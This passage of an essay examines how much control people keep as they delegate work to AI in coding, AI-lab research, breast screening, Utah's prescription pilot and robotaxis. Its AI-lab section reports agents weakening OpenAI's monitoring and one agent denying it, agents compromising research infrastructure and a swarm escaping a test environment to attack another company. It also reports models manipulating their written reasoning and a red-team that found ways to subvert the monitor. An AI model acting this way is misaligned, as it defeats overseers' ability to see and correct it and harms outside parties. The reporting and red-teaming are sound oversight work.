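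Treadwell called the measures temporary, and the news reports were published before the 90 days ended, so they don't show whether any of the checks lasted. By the end of June, Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer and vice-president at Amazon Security, was arguing publicly against relying on human approval. He predicted that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions will start well but soon do "a poor job". Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, summarises his alternative, in which each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions, the logs record whom it was acting for, and that person remains responsible for the result. Hembree points out that Amazon also sells services for running agents, which would be worth much less if a person had to approve every step.

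The Amazon case therefore only modestly supports the claim about errors. Failures led the company to add checks quickly where the losses were greatest. But it did not return to approving each action, and it presented the broader measures as temporary.

Individual programmers have restored manual approval more selectively. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed three of Anthropic's customers, presumably among the more satisfied. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, turns off auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks every action himself. An engineer at Nuro, a driverless-car company, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads each of the agent's comments on colleagues' code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three kept human approval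 for actions that would be hard to undo and were few enough for a person to review properly.

### Who controls a coding agent

People still set the goals, though these can be very broad. Before going home, an engineer at Nuro can ask an agent to improve a measure of driving performance. Overnight the agent studies errors, proposes changes and runs experiments, making most of the decisions about how to improve the measure. By morning it has pull requests ready for review.

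Rules and classifiers now approve most individual actions. People retain formal authority, since any user can return to manual approval and an employer can switch auto mode off for everyone. The average user may have given up little real control, because the trial suggests that most users were not exercising much. Users who had been reading every request carefully gave up more.

Errors are most likely to escape notice after the agent has finished. Automated tests and AI reviewers catch many of them, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of changes reached the product without a person looking at them. If the AI reviewers began to miss a certain kind of error, the staff would probably learn about it from customers.

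Programmers can easily stop a coding agent and can usually undo its changes to code, but they cannot undo a leak of private data or, in some cases, the deletion of a database. Giving up agents altogether would be harder for a company that now depends on their extra output. Its staff could probably still write software by hand, since most of them did so two years ago, but they would have to maintain a lot of code that none of them had written or read.

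When an agent causes damage, the programmer often gets the blame, though the employer and its customers bear the losses. Brandwine considers himself responsible for an outage even if his agent wrote and ran the script that caused it. The engineer at Gusto says much the same, and he checks each command by hand when the stakes are high. A programmer running four agents at once is just as responsible but much less able to prevent the harm.

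## AI research inside AI companies

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic use AI agents to develop their next models. If competition pushes people out of decisions, it should happen early at these companies, which have strong rivals and can use their newest agents before anyone else. Their researchers know more about agents than almost any other users, so if these researchers can't supervise them, a hospital or a ministry probably can't either. The companies are also building the systems that everyone else will delegate to. A flaw that nobody notices in one model could carry over into the models it helps to build.

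The case matters to the stable-oversight forecast too, because recursive self-improvement is one development that Narayanan thinks could break his framework.

### What researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides AI research into deciding what to pursue, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. Researchers gave agents more of each kind of work between January and August. At first they used agents mostly to write code, then increasingly for technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote.

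By mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked, up from less than one before June. This measures activity, but an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, on average.

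Agents have also replaced some conversations between colleagues. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This saves time, but staff may also have learned from these sessions how the company's systems fail.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI's share of new code across Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, and human developers review that code.

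### What people keep

OpenAI says its staff still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and make the final decisions on scaling up, stopping or releasing a system. The small amount of planning that agents write is consistent with this but does not prove it, because an agent that suggests one good experiment in a sentence may influence a project more than one that writes thousands of lines of code.

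A better question is whether people still supply the ideas, and the answer seems to be changing. When OpenAI's interviewees discussed ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model released in September, they credited those ideas to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They also complained about agents' research judgement, but one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

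An outside test found that advantage still large in early October. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human technique, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. But Epoch AI compared the agents with only one human invention, and agents might do better at finding others.

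If AI agents come to propose experiments, run them and summarise the results, a researcher who chooses among the summaries will be in much the same position as Aghion and Tirole's manager. She will still have the right to decide, but she will need to study some of the work herself to decide well.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set itself two targets. The first was an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own measurements, OpenAI met this target. The second is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and OpenAI reports "strong progress" towards it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) explains that this system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human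 supervision. OpenAI says that the system should still work under human supervision, and admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

AI agents still need a good deal of help. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks they completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Some of the increase may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, rather than from better agents. A researcher who delegates ten of the longer tasks can expect agents to fail at six or seven of them, and has to find out which ones failed.

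Agents' ability also varies widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Checking is therefore one of the first research jobs that OpenAI's staff can sensibly delegate, even though the stable-oversight forecast predicts that people will keep it.

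### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Google DeepMind gave two rather different answers within seven weeks. Google's October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some of the work was being automated, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. Google's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

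In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own and that he expected people to keep overseeing it.

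The statements are partly compatible. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and AI could have helped prepare them faster without speeding up the underlying gains in capability. But Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with better models as well as faster releases, which is harder to reconcile with the October report. Google also had reason to be cautious in a safety report, where acceleration would raise the question of whether the company should continue, and enthusiastic when an executive was discussing a run of new products.

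The 88% figure is better evidence about control than either statement. It implies that about 12% of code changes went through with no human steering or contribution. It does not show how much people decided in the other 88%, where steering might mean redesigning the change or just answering one question.

The evidence of acceleration is stronger at Anthropic. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. This finding did not come from a controlled experiment, and it is hard for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic made the redactions to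 avoid helping other developers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what such a figure would mean for the researchers. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If algorithms alone caused overall progress to double, they must have been improving more than twice as fast, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

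√(*L* × *C*)

where *L* is labour and *C* is computing power. With *C* unchanged, discovering improvements twice as fast requires four times the labour, and three times as fast requires nine. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

These numbers are rough, and Cotra calls the tenfold estimate very uncertain. But if AI is adding that much labour, the same people are responsible for about ten times as much research, so each piece can get only about a tenth of the human attention it used to, even if every researcher is as careful as before.

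Anthropic has promised to watch for this kind of change. Its safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI's automation of research as a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its review of Anthropic's risk report, thinks the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already passed the company's early warning threshold. A company that both sets such a threshold and decides whether it has crossed it can easily be late to recognize that it has, particularly when outsiders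 cannot publish the evidence.

### One person and many agents

Anthropic's large projects of autumn 2026 show that a few people can direct many agents. In September, the company published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) says that one researcher directed them. The researcher did not need to read everything, because a program checked each step.

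In a biology project the same month, about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It is less clear how much people directed that search. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research on a similar finding at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN he thought people had probably guided the agents more than Anthropic suggested.

AI research is harder to supervise than formal proof because no program can certify that an experiment was well designed. Even in mathematics, errors can spread when agents build on one another's results. OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematical results on 6 October, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others.

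Teams of agents can also behave less safely than single agents. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues compared the two on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, a problem familiar from human organisations, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems.

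Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help, but naming a safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. Srinivasan and colleagues did not study the research teams inside AI companies, so the size of the effect there is unknown. But their findings suggest that having many potential checkers is not enough to make a large team of agents supervise itself, and that a person directing such a team can improve its behaviour with little effort by deciding who is responsible for what.

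### How people watch the agents

Nobody could review everything these agents do, so OpenAI runs an internal system that monitors them for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. One important source of evidence is the agent's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that this source is becoming less useful. Advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning, and they can sometimes complete complicated tasks without writing any. According to Kahn, Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a limit on how fast AI can progress.

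From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI let two outside researchers test its monitoring of internal AI agents. Rein, of METR, and Kaufman, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the company's internal code and documents and the monitor's instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They looked for gaps in coverage and for ways an agent could in principle disable or subvert the system. They found both and gave OpenAI a 61-page report.

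In October, OpenAI also disclosed cases in which its agents had weakened the company's internal monitoring while carrying out tasks. One agent then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested the agents might simply have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation.

OpenAI has since begun monitoring every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks. The company now also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim when Reuters published *AI safety group METR finds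 flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

Supporters of the stable-oversight forecast can reasonably point out that OpenAI invited scrutiny, learned of faults and acted on them. But the company learned how much agent activity its monitor missed only after agents were already running for more hours than the human staff worked. Delegation had grown faster than oversight, and OpenAI caught up partly because it chose to allow outside scrutiny.

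### Whether a company can slow down

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. People exercised real authority in both cases by stopping valuable work at short notice.

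On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power that researchers allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed. The amount they allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the reduction. OpenAI concludes that when a new restriction is imposed, computing power will naturally shift to other uses. A rule that restricts one model may therefore protect people from that model while barely slowing the company's research.

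Pachocki wants companies to go further. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies agree on shared safety standards, but he also thinks the need to build defences is the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. A company that accepts both arguments can justify either slowing down or speeding up, depending on what its rivals are doing.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a more deliberate slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026. He said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making AI more capable.

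The delay shows that a leading company can give up some time without waiting for a law or an accident, which is evidence against the strongest claims about competition. However, Anthropic continues smaller-scale research, and the delay may achieve little. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

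The 14-day wait is a more direct test of whether a competitor can slow delegation, because it limits what researchers may hand to their newest model. Its cost depends on how much better that model is at research. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days sets the company back by

*w* × (1 − 1/*k*)

days of work at the new speed. With an invented speed-up of 20%, a 14-day wait costs a little over two days. If the new model doubled the speed, the wait would cost seven. The rule is therefore cheap while each model improves research only slightly, and it becomes expensive as AI takes over more of the work. Kulveit and colleagues would expect companies to abandon it at that point. Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment, and nobody yet knows whether it would keep to the rule if a rival pulled ahead.

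### Who controls the research

The companies say that people choose the goals and decide which systems to train and release. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay show that people have kept these powers in practice. People have less control over the steps in between. Agents supply some of the ideas and a growing share of the code and analysis on which people base their choices.

People rarely need to approve an agent's individual actions, because the automated reviewers that now check commands for programmers can also check them for researchers. Human approval comes later, when the consequences are larger. In one example from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed a fault in a data-processing system, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer's approval is a meaningful check only if the engineer can judge the tests.

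The arrangement is weakest at noticing errors. The companies rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems, and OpenAI learned from outsiders how much its monitor could miss. Subtle research errors are even harder to find than forbidden actions, because a poorly designed experiment may not break any rule.

People can stop a training run and return to an earlier version of a model, but they would find it much harder to remove a flaw that had already influenced several later models, or to go back to doing the research themselves. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months' access to frontier agents. Those researchers could presumably still work without agents, but a company would expect to fall behind if it were the only one to do so.

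Failed experiments hurt the AI companies that run them, but failures of control may harm people outside those companies. In the incident that preceded OpenAI's pause, a swarm of its agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, another company, which had no say in how OpenAI supervised them.

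## Medical decisions in breast screening and prescription renewal

AI companies can decide for themselves how much research to hand to agents. Doctors and hospitals have less freedom, because the law reserves many medical decisions for licensed people and patients can sue over mistakes. If outside rules can keep people in control of AI systems, they should be able to do so in medicine.

### How the Swedish trial sorted scans

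In traditional breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Most scans show no cancer, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely reduce radiologists' workload. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readings.

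In the AI group, screening worked as follows:

1. The AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.
3. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.
4. The radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests.

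The trial's interim results showed a 44% cut in the number of readings, as ecancer reports. If a share *q* of scans gets two readings and the rest get one, the saving compared with two readings for everyone is

(1 − *q*)/2

A 44% saving means *q* was about 12%, so roughly 88% of women had one radiologist look at their scan instead of two.

The full results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. False alarms were no more common with AI.

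Interval cancers are a good test because they include the cancers that screening missed. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% reduction (HealthDay, 2026). That is about 82 women compared with 93, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show only that AI-supported screening was not worse, which it did.

Radiologists using AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next round. Some of the additional cancers might safely have been found at the next scan, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the more favourable view that the benefit is probably real, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph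 nodes.

People made the final decision about every woman in the trial, but the AI system determined how much human attention each scan received. It also changed how often radiologists could expect to find cancer in the scans they read. In past scans from Norway's screening programme, the software version used in the trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If the same was true in Sweden, a radiologist would find a cancer in about one in 20 of the top-scoring scans but only about one in 1,000 of the others. People are bad at watching for such rare events, and a low score gives them another reason to relax. But the trial's results already include any such lapses, and screening with the AI system did at least as well as two unaided readers.

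### Removing the last reader

A screening programme could go further and let AI clear the low-scoring scans with no human reader. Tests of AI working alone provide some support for this. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites one system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists on scans from earlier studies.

Researchers also tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services in England. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the system detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, with slightly more false alarms. Both rates are lower than the Swedish ones, partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted more of the cancers that appeared later. In a simulation, replacing the second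 reader with AI cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%.

The same researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the score at which the system flagged a scan. If a programme had no human readers for most scans, its staff might not notice such a problem until interval cancers began to rise, months or years later.

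The Norwegian data show roughly what the last reader contributes. If the software had cleared every scan below the top score, it would have missed 12.9% of the cancers found at screening, or 6.5% with a newer version. A programme could miss fewer cancers by letting the software clear only the lowest-scoring scans. The software also gave its top score to about 45% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, so it can detect signs that radiologists miss.

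Missing a cancer is so harmful that reading 1,000 scans to find one is probably still worthwhile. But with the newer version, the last reader would have about half as many cancers to find, and the case for keeping that reader weakens with each improvement.

In the Swedish trial, a radiologist read every scan, and the other studies used past scans or ran alongside normal care, so none of them shows what happens when AI clears a woman's scan alone. Existing rules are also an obstacle to this. European guidelines recommend two readings, and Germany's programme requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Germany would have to change its rules even to copy the Swedish arrangement.

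### When doctors lose the AI

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, colonoscopy is the other area where randomised trials have found strong evidence that AI helps. The doctor examines the bowel with a camera while the AI highlights possible growths.

An observational study of Polish clinics, published in 2025, compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the clinics began using it for other patients. Doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of these unaided procedures after the clinics introduced AI. This is more direct evidence of deskilling than programmers' accounts of their own decline, because it measures trained doctors' work on real patients.

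The study does not prove that AI caused the decline. The researchers did not randomly assign clinics or patients, so the later patients may have had fewer growths to find, or the clinics may have been busier. Doctors might also have kept their skills but concentrated less when the AI was off, in which case they could recover quickly. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and then test everyone without it.

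The Swedish trial compared breast screening with and without AI, so it does not show how well radiologists would read mammograms after relying on AI for years and then losing it.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has planned to delegate more to AI, but for a simpler decision: whether to renew a prescription for a chronic condition. A system made by the company Doctronic assesses renewal requests, and doctors are to check fewer of its decisions as evidence builds up. State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah can waive particular rules for one company for a limited time. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

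A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against a database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If medical guidelines support a renewal, it authorises another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor. The system covers about 190 drugs and may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

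The agreement sets out three phases:

- *Phase one:* a doctor reviews each decision for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives the prescription.
- *Phase two:* a doctor reviews every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but only afterwards.
- *Phase three:* doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state later made the first step harder. Each group of drugs must now pass 250 prescriptions separately, and the office must approve the move to phase two. The state also removed two drugs from the list, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Even so, 250 is a small number. If doctors caught every harmful error and found none in 250 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence, by the standard statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases.

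Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. Either the first or the second doctor found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Doctors considered the system overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it did not recommend renewal.

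The review behind the 97% figure favored the AI. A second doctor looked only at cases where the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on information the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it had failed to ask something important. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

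In its spring 2026 status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system.

The pilot was still in phase one in August, so doctors were approving every renewal and the planned reduction in their role had not begun. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work". The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and the office must decide whether to extend it.

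### Moving the legal boundary

Utah's doctors had little say at first. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal, and noted that the board's role was advisory. The safety argument addressed the board's worry about phase one but not about the later phases. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

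The officials also reassured the board that Doctronic's system could not start new prescriptions. By September, Utah had authorised a different company, Nolla Health, to let AI start prescriptions for mild and moderate acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The system can prescribe only preapproved treatments applied to the skin.

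Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, sits on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she had warned that people approve one use of AI and soon accept far more than they first intended. Utah had already approved a second company to renew psychiatric drugs, and State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, included a request for help assessing about 40 more proposals.

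These steps resemble the delegation forecast, except that Utah's officials publish each agreement, limit its scope and give it an end date, whereas the programmers who exempted their coding agents from approval did so separately and privately. In the acne pilot, full human review must also resume immediately if a patient is severely injured. Nobody has yet had to use that rule in a service that many patients depend on.

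Federal law could still stop the expansion, because a state cannot waive it. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device that needs federal review. The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but that could change. Some other states have moved in the opposite direction from Utah and passed laws to ensure that only people can hold medical licences, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a law firm's briefing.

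### Liability and payment

Every AI renewal in Utah carries the name of a licensed doctor. The office says patients keep all their usual legal remedies and companies must have malpractice insurance or insure themselves. It also says the licensing standards for the responsible doctors are "untouched".

The agreement with Doctronic is harder to reconcile with that last assurance. The state's licensing division promises not to enforce several professional conduct rules against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, if the doctor relies on the AI and has no direct contact with the patient. In phase three, a doctor's name could therefore appear on renewals the doctor had never seen, with no risk to the doctor's licence. This protects doctors from blame for decisions they did not make, but it also removes one reason for them to check those decisions.

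An injured patient could still sue Doctronic or, possibly, the doctor. Mello says courts have not worked out how liability applies in such cases, mostly because nobody has brought one. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI. If the insurer bases the premium on how often the system makes mistakes, the policy could encourage careful checking even without discipline from the licensing division.

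Doctronic, however, has a strong financial reason to reach phase three. Patients pay $4 for a renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026), which covers very little of a doctor's time; a video visit with a doctor costs $39. Because patients pay the fee themselves, the service does not have to wait for insurers to accept decisions made by AI. Utah still lists insurers' payment for AI services among the policy questions to examine.

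### Who controls a scan and a prescription

| | Swedish trial | Utah, phase one | Utah, phase three (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the goal?** | The screening programme | The patient and the original prescriber | The patient and the original prescriber |
| **Who approves the action?** | One or two radiologists | A Doctronic doctor | The AI system |
| **Who would notice an error?** | A second radiologist for top-scoring scans; otherwise doctors who later diagnose a cancer | The reviewing doctor, a pharmacist or the patient | A pharmacist or the patient; a doctor for 5–10% of renewals |
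| **Who can stop or undo it?** | The programme, if it has enough radiologists | The state or Doctronic | The state or Doctronic |
| **Who bears the loss?** | The woman whose cancer goes unfound | The patient; Doctronic or its insurer if a court finds it liable | The patient; Doctronic or its insurer if a court finds it liable |

Errors are easier to discover in breast screening than in prescription renewal. If the AI and the radiologist both miss a woman's cancer, other doctors will probably diagnose it eventually, and screening programmes can count these cases and compare them with earlier years. A wrong renewal may go undetected because a patient who feels worse might blame the illness. The doctor who first prescribed the drug might recognise the problem, but Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic does not tell that doctor about the renewal and leaves patients to do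 so.

Withdrawing the AI would be easier in Utah than in breast screening. Either side can end the Utah agreement at any time, and patients could go back to asking their own doctors, as most people still do. A screening programme that had relied on single readings for ten years might have trained far fewer radiologists, so although it would still have the right to restore the second reading, it might not have the staff to do it.

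## Driverless cars

In the Swedish trial a radiologist read every scan, and in Utah a doctor still approves every renewal. Driverless taxis leave more to the AI. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was running them in 13 American metropolitan areas. Nobody outside the car could approve each turn of the wheel, so any human control has to take another form.

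### Two routes to removing the driver

A company can sell driver assistance that gradually takes over more of the driving while a person at the wheel supervises, or it can automate all of the driving from the start within a limited area. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by American car insurers, explains the industry's levels of automation. Level 2 systems need a driver who is ready to take over at all times. Level 3 systems need a driver who responds when the car signals. Level 4 systems need no driver under certain conditions, such as within a mapped area. Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere, do not yet exist.

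Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, tried driver assistance first. In 2012 it lent employees from outside the team cars that could steer themselves on freeways. The volunteers promised to watch the road and knew a camera was filming them, but they soon stopped paying attention. One turned round at 65 mph to look for a laptop in the back seat so he could charge his phone. Google's engineers reasoned that a better system would make drivers even less attentive, and decided to build a car that never needed its passenger to take over.

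The volunteers relaxed much as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did. Gradual delegation can therefore pass through a dangerous middle stage, in which people stop supervising a system that still needs supervision.

Waymo instead expanded gradually from place to place. Its cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024, according to Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, and it added other cities during that time. Trained, paid test drivers still supervise some of its cars, but customers don't have to. Organisations could copy this approach with AI agents by handing over a narrow kind of task completely once tests show that the agent can do it, then widening the range later.

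### What people still do for a Waymo car

A Waymo car can request help from a remote worker when its software is uncertain what to do. Futurism reports that Waymo told Senator Ed Markey the worker's answer is advice "which the system can decide to use or reject". This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a machine advises the person who decides. In February 2026, Waymo said that remote staff could get a stopped car to move in rare cases but had never moved one of its robotaxis on American roads, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

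By Waymo's count, about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time that month for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one worker for about 43 cars, or fewer if only cars on the road are counted. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that remote staff assisted the cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 times per 100 rides and 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. The rate per mile had not fallen since the previous quarter. If it applied to the four million miles a week that Waymo was driving in February, each worker on duty would have received a request roughly every 35 minutes.

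These workers do not have to watch a screen for rare failures, because the car alerts them. But they can't help if the car doesn't detect its own mistake. Waymo recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis in 2026 for driving into freeway construction zones, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Remote staff can also fall behind when many cars need help at once. This happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests at dark traffic lights, and stationary cars added to the traffic jams.

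Outsiders know less about other companies' remote staff. Senator Markey asked seven operators how often their remote workers step in and accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency", according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

People also decide where the cars may go. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It needs permission to expand in California, where the Public Utilities Commission approved service across 18 counties in August. State regulators can also suspend a company's permits.

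### How often Waymo's cars crash

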